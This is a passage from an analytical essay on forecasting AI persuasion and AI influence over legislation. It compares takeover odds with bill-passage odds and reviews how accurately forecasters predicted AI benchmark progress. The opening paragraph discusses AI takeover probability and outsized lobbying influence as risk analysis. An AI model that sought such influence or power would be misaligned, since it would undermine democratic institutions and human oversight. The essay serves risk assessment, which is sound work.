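The effect of a tenfold increase in the odds depends on the starting probability. It would raise the chance of a takeover from 0.1% to only about 1%, but it would raise an ordinary bill's chance of passing from 17% to 67%, and three such bills would have a 30% chance of all passing. A tenfold limit could therefore keep a dictatorship unlikely and still allow far more influence over legislation than any human lobby in the 98-issue study seems to have had.

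All these forecasts depend heavily on how persuasive AI becomes, and there has been little chance to test forecasts of AI persuasiveness. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its systems "High" or above for persuasion, before safety measures, by the end of 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk category that April, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was too low.

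### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress much more often than overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

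Some of the forecasting errors were very large. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

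Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found, however, that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was about 20 points too low.

Forecasters have also been better at predicting AI's effects on society than at predicting its abilities. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Influence over legislation is probably more like GDP than like a mathematics test, because it depends on how quickly institutions change as well as on what AI can do.

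Their record is therefore a good reason to expect capable lobbying agents several years earlier than the typical forecaster would. It is a weaker reason to expect those agents to win more often, because a better model does not give the Senate more floor time or a committee chair more hours. But forecasts of AI's effect on society have been accurate for only a short period, and forecasters are now revising them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, found that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.
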